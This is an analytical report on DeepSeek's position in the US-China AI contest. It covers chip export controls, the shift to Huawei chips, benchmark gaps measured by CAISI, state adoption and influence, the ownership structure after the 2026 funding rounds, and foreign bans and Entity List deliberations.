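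Amodei had called for a ban on the H20, and R1 strengthened the case for one, because a chip that is good at running models is especially useful for models that write long answers. According to Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, the US government began to require a licence for H20 sales to China in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote down its inventory by $5.5 billion. About three months later, in July, Huang announced in Beijing that Washington had approved shipments again (Geopolitechs, *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*).

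In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20. In 2025 the US did not try the steady, well-enforced controls that Amodei had argued for.

DeepSeek nevertheless remained short of chips. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, which neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed. According to the minutes, Liang attributed all the differences from the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. It considered itself 12 to 18 months behind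 the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power.

In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the biggest American companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and predicted that the controls would greatly widen the gap. If the minutes are genuine, either the gap did widen or Amodei had overestimated DeepSeek's stock. The controls are not the only reason, though, because money had also become a problem by 2026. Liang pointed out that China invests less in AI, and said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all of the $7.4 billion it had just raised.

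The same figures give a rough idea of how far ahead a lead in chips puts a company. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a company with a twentieth of its rivals' computing power should reach each level about 26 months after them, since $\ln 20 / \ln 4 \approx 2.2$ years. DeepSeek put its delay at 12 to 18 months. So a large lead in chips does seem to produce a lead in models, but a smaller one than this calculation would give. Distillation or better engineering could explain the difference.

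### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

Huang's prediction about Chinese chips has held up better for running models than for training them. In June 2026, Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that engineers had refined a DeepSeek model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with the far more complex process of training. That September, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), DeepSeek was planning to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in a new data centre. It meant to use them to answer users' questions and had no plans to train models on them.

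By December, DeepSeek was serving its V4.1 Flash model to large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend chips, and it published the software that makes this possible. Teams that wanted to use Huawei chips previously had to adapt software written for Nvidia's, which was slow and expensive, so DeepSeek has also lowered a barrier for other Chinese companies. It is also working closely with Huawei to influence the design of future chips, according to *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026).

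The harder test will be DeepSeek's next major model, V5. In November, industry sources told a Chinese newspaper that DeepSeek would train it on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li gives 2027 as the date (*DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). If V5 is competitive, Amodei's claim that Chinese chips would not compete "any time soon" will look wrong, at least about their quality.

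The number of chips Huawei can make is a separate problem. In the investor minutes, DeepSeek rated Huawei's newest system as comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in performance and price, but named production capacity as the main constraint. The schedule for the Inner Mongolia data centre also depends on Huawei's output. Even the full 160,000 chips would be a small fraction of the millions that Amodei thought decisive.

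### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026).

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the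 limit equals about 760 H100s. The 512 H800s that trained R1-Zero would have been under the limit, but the 2,048 that trained V3 would have been well over it.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there might divert them. American-owned users are exempt from this requirement. The rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025.

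Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months, but people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the gap could grow to a year or longer if it lost its overseas computing power. Z.AI, already late with GLM-5.5, might not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These are anonymous forecasts, made a week after the rule took effect, and companies may still find substitutes. But they suggest that Chinese developers had relied heavily on American chips abroad. If so, their progress before November 2026 doesn't show that they could manage without those chips.

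### How far behind Chinese models are

The most detailed official comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first, from September 2025, which compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Another comparison found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek and cost 35% less on average.

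DeepSeek had improved on cost by the time CAISI tested V4 Pro. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model costs less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. Its results against GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best public model, varied enormously:

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 97% | 100% |
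| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

To combine the results, CAISI gave each model a capability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)})$. It then found the values that best fit all the scores and converted them to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put DeepSeek about eight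 months behind.

On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, so it has an interest in the result too. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included two that are not public, which makes its figure more convincing than DeepSeek's.

Other estimates of the gap look much smaller because they measure scores instead of time. Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was 6% in June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave about 3% in October. In CAISI's results, the leading models all score close to 100% on the easier tests, so a delay of many months can appear as a difference of only a few per cent.

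Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been between four and 14 months behind American ones since 2023, and seven months behind on average. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of one American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another index. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

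As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are an estimated four to eight months behind the best publicly available American models. The gap is wider in some areas, including hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 32.2% overall in a hacking assessment by British and American government testers, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

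By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese companies have followed closely despite the controls, but every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. How closely they could follow on their own is harder to judge. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the US through smuggled chips, distillation and other means. The usual estimates combine the two, so they may understate how far behind Chinese companies would be if the US cut off that access.

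## The Chinese government's embrace of DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang Wenfeng attended a symposium in Beijing held by China's premier, Li Qiang. According to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), Li wanted comments from experts, entrepreneurs and others on the government's annual work report. Officials must have chosen Liang before R1 came out, so DeepSeek's earlier models had probably earned him the invitation. Four weeks later, Liang attended a meeting with Xi Jinping.

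### Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs

The meeting on 17 February was the first high-level symposium on private business since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). Six entrepreneurs spoke, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. Liang attended but didn't speak. Liu's *In from the cold?* also lists Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, among the guests, but he didn't speak either.

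Ma's presence mattered because regulators had stopped the share sale of his Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, in November 2020, days before trading was due to start. They then cracked down on other internet companies and on private tutoring.

Xi told the entrepreneurs that their difficulties were "localized rather than systemic, temporary rather than long-lasting", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). He promised fairer access to markets and finance, and action against arbitrary fines and inspections. He also asked them to serve the nation and contribute more to technological innovation, and warned that the state would punish illegal conduct by any company.

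Many people took this show of support as the end of the crackdown. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) called it only a "symbolic" end, since officials had in practice stopped the campaign years earlier. The Japan Times (2025) pointed out that a similar show of support in 2018 had proved fleeting, and the crackdown began two years later.

DeepSeek made it easier to win support for the change of policy, but did not cause it. *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise*, a policy briefing, credits DeepSeek's emergence with improving the mood around private companies, and Chinese shares in Hong Kong had been rising steeply since January. Investors studied the symposium's guest list closely. The heads of Baidu, JD.com and ByteDance were missing, and shares in some of their companies fell, according to heise online's *China*.

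### Adoption by officials, hospitals and the military

Chinese institutions began installing DeepSeek's models within weeks of R1's release. The three state telecom operators added them to their cloud services in early February. That month Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek to help with official paperwork. Elsewhere, officials reportedly used the models to draft legal judgments and to search surveillance video for missing people.

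Hospitals adopted DeepSeek's models especially fast. In *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems* (2025), Tien Yin Wong of Tsinghua University and colleagues asked whether this was "too fast, too soon". At least 300 hospitals had started using the models for diagnosis or to support medical decisions. Wong and colleagues worried that doctors would rely on answers that were plausible but wrong, which was a reasonable concern given R1's weak factual recall.

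Some authorities also tried to slow the adoption of AI. In February 2025, Hunan province's health insurance regulator forbade the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. That October, the national internet regulator and the state planning agency told government departments to avoid building duplicate systems and to use AI models only to assist staff.

From March 2025, parts of the armed forces used DeepSeek in non-combat roles, including in military hospitals, the paramilitary People's Armed Police and the bodies that organise national mobilisation.

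Because R1 was open-weight, these users could run it without DeepSeek's help or knowledge, and institutions with confidential records could keep them on their own servers. The rapid adoption shows official enthusiasm, and probably some eagerness to please Beijing, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek was working for the government.

### Hangzhou's success and the limits on travel

In early 2025 the Chinese press began to group DeepSeek with five other Hangzhou start-ups as the "Six Little Dragons". The others were the robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics, the video game studio Game Science, the brain-interface company BrainCo and the design software maker Manycore. Newspapers in neighbouring Jiangsu province asked why Nanjing, with its many universities, had not produced anything similar.

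Hangzhou's government wanted more companies like DeepSeek. After DeepSeek's success, the city promised to increase its science spending by at least 15% a year and to direct 15% of its existing industrial-policy funds to new technologies.

DeepSeek's success also led to restrictions. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in March 2025 that High-Flyer was holding some DeepSeek employees' passports and that some staff could not travel abroad freely because they might know trade secrets or state secrets. It also reported that Zhejiang officials were screening investors before they could meet the company. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the US.

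Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, the government was treating DeepSeek's staff as a national asset within two months of R1's release. It is less clear who decided that the company should keep the passports, since an employer might do so on its own to stop rivals from hiring its engineers.

### Who deserves the credit for R1

One view is that R1 came from a private laboratory, funded by High-Flyer, that the state had overlooked. In 2017, the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead China's national AI platforms. In 2024, regulators even tightened the rules on the kind of computerised trading that High-Flyer depended on.

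The opposing view is that the state supplied DeepSeek's talent. Xi made a version of this argument at the symposium, where he listed China's education system, talent and infrastructure among the advantages private companies enjoy. Liang earned two degrees at Zhejiang University, a public institution, and hired mostly from other Chinese universities. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

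These views explain different things. Public universities help to explain why a Chinese company could assemble such a team, but Baidu and Alibaba could hire from the same universities and had more money and official backing. DeepSeek's private funding and Liang's choices better explain why it succeeded first. The state deserves a good deal of the credit for R1 because of its talent policy, but very little for its attempts to pick winning companies.

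### Whether DeepSeek answers to the state

A third view is that R1's origins no longer matter, because DeepSeek now has to do what the government wants. The company's fundraising in 2026 is a partial test of this view, because DeepSeek had never taken outside money before and state investors could have used the fundraising to buy control.

That did not happen in the first round, which closed in June. There had been speculation that the state's main chip investment fund would lead it, but Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of personal money. State investors played a much larger part in the second round, according to figures from The Information that the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) relayed:

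| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| National AI fund | about 1 billion | about 1 billion |
| All state investors | about 2% of the round | about 27% of the round |

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites company records that list China Mobile, China Telecom and an entity under Citic Securities, and puts DeepSeek's value after the round at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

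The state's 27% share of the October funding round gave it less than 5% of DeepSeek, because new investors together received about 17% of the company. The national AI fund's earlier purchase brings the state's total to roughly 5%, or somewhat more if other investors were also using state money.

After the second round, Liang still owned about 67.4% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly, down from about 81.7%, the technology site IT Home (2026) calculated. The 31 outside investors named in the November records bought shares in a partnership that owns part of DeepSeek. Liang controls the company that manages this partnership, and the investors have no votes in DeepSeek, according to Hangzhou Net (2026). In the first round, only the national AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek. Its stake is 0.39%, according to Chuanguan News (2026).

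Liang also seems to have dictated the terms. STAR Market Daily (2026) reports that investors who asked for better conditions had almost no room to negotiate, and that one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a partnership. The funding is therefore strong evidence that the state does not control DeepSeek as an owner.

The Chinese government can influence a company without owning shares in it. Its rules require public chatbots to respect "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's app has deleted its own answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. People who download R1 can avoid that filter, though their copies sometimes repeat official positions too. In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The rules apply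 to every Chinese AI company, so they aren't evidence of a special relationship between the government and DeepSeek.

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, but went back to Nvidia's chips for training after persistent technical problems. The government could evidently influence an important engineering decision, but DeepSeek could reverse it when the results were bad.

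The state may soon have more leverage over DeepSeek, because the company would need the securities regulator's consent to list in Shanghai. Yicai (2026) reported that DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare the listing and plans to apply at the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027. On current evidence, Liang appears to run the company within limits set by the government. Those limits could become much tighter without a change in ownership.

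### Bans on official devices

Foreign governments were more interested in where DeepSeek's users' data went than in who owned the company. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to block its chatbot on 30 January 2025, after the company failed to resolve the authority's privacy concerns. In early February, Australia told its government departments to remove all DeepSeek products, applications and web services from their systems. Taiwan advised its departments against using the service, and the US Navy had already warned its members not to use it.

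South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek in February. In April its privacy regulator announced that DeepSeek had transferred personal information about more than a million South Koreans to China without their consent. DeepSeek's representative in the country partly acknowledged that the company had fallen short of local law. Beijing responded to the restrictions by saying that it had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This assurance is narrow because Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services.

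The American defence act for 2026 required the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or owned by High-Flyer from their devices and those of their contractors. It allowed exceptions for research, testing and some national security work.

These bans are easy to justify for DeepSeek's app, which sends what officials type to servers in China. The case is weaker for a copy of R1 downloaded to a computer the user controls, because the copy doesn't need to send anything to DeepSeek. The remaining risks with such a copy are biased answers, insecure code and hidden behaviour that nobody has found yet.

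### The military charge and the Entity List

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

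Reuters' own reporting that October supported part of this. Reuters found a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and it also described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that used them. Military interest had therefore spread beyond hospitals and paperwork. But anyone, including an army, can use an open-weight model without its maker's cooperation. To show that DeepSeek helped willingly, the US would need evidence of contracts, technical assistance or shared data, and the official published none.

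An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the US Entity List in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the US held off on listing them, according to a Reuters report described in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to anyone on the list, and the government usually refuses. *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) attributes the planned listing to DeepSeek's alleged support for China's military and intelligence operations.

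The Commerce Department never published the decision. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), which summarized Reuters' report, the Trump administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had been trying since late 2025 to keep Chinese companies off the list. By June 2026 the US had added nobody to the list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade, so the delay doesn't mean that officials had changed their minds about DeepSeek.

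China's foreign ministry responded on 17 June by urging the US to stop "politicizing, instrumentalizing and weaponizing" trade and technology (Global Times, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026). The ministry did not address the claim that DeepSeek had helped the military. Less than two weeks earlier, the Pentagon had added Alibaba and Baidu to a separate list of companies it links to China's military. This showed that the administration was still willing to accuse Chinese AI companies publicly when the penalty was milder, since that list mainly restricts business with the Defense Department.
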